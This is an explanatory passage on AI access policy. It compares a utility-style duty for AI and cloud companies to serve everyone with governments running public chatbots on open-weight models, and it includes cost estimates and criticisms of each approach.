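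A duty to serve would make AI more like electricity. In many places, an electricity company must supply any customer in its area who pays, at prices a regulator approves. A similar rule could require cloud companies to rent computing to competitors on the same terms as to other customers, and AI companies to offer everyone a basic service. If that service were light chat, it would be affordable. At 7 cents per person per month, it would cost about $7 billion a year for 8 billion people, while a daily assistant at $5 per person per month would cost $480 billion a year.

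Regulators require electricity companies to serve everyone at regulated prices largely because most homes have only one set of wires, whereas people can switch chatbots in a minute. If regulators imposed the same duty on AI companies, they would have to keep redefining basic service as models improved, and price controls during a shortage could discourage companies from building the data centres that would end it. AI companies also need to be able to refuse people who use their models to commit crimes. The case for a duty is stronger for cloud companies than for chatbots, because an AI developer can't quickly move a million chips' worth of work and its cloud provider may also compete with it.

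Governments could also buy chips and run open-weight models on them for the public. At the earlier ratios, the European Union would need around 23,000 accelerators, costing $1.8 billion up front, to give light chat to all of its roughly 450 million people. A daily assistant for everyone would take about 1.5 million accelerators and $115 billion. Europe could therefore easily afford a public chatbot, which could keep running if a foreign company or government cut off a commercial one.

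However, a public service would still buy its chips from the same few companies, and during a shortage its purchases would help push up prices for everyone else. Lee and colleagues mention a similar criticism, that the National AI Research Resource, an American plan for public computing, would depend on the companies it was meant to counterbalance. People might also be reluctant to tell a government chatbot about their health, debts or politics, so the service would need strong privacy rules and independent management. A government could gain some of the same benefits for less money by reserving capacity with several competing cloud companies.
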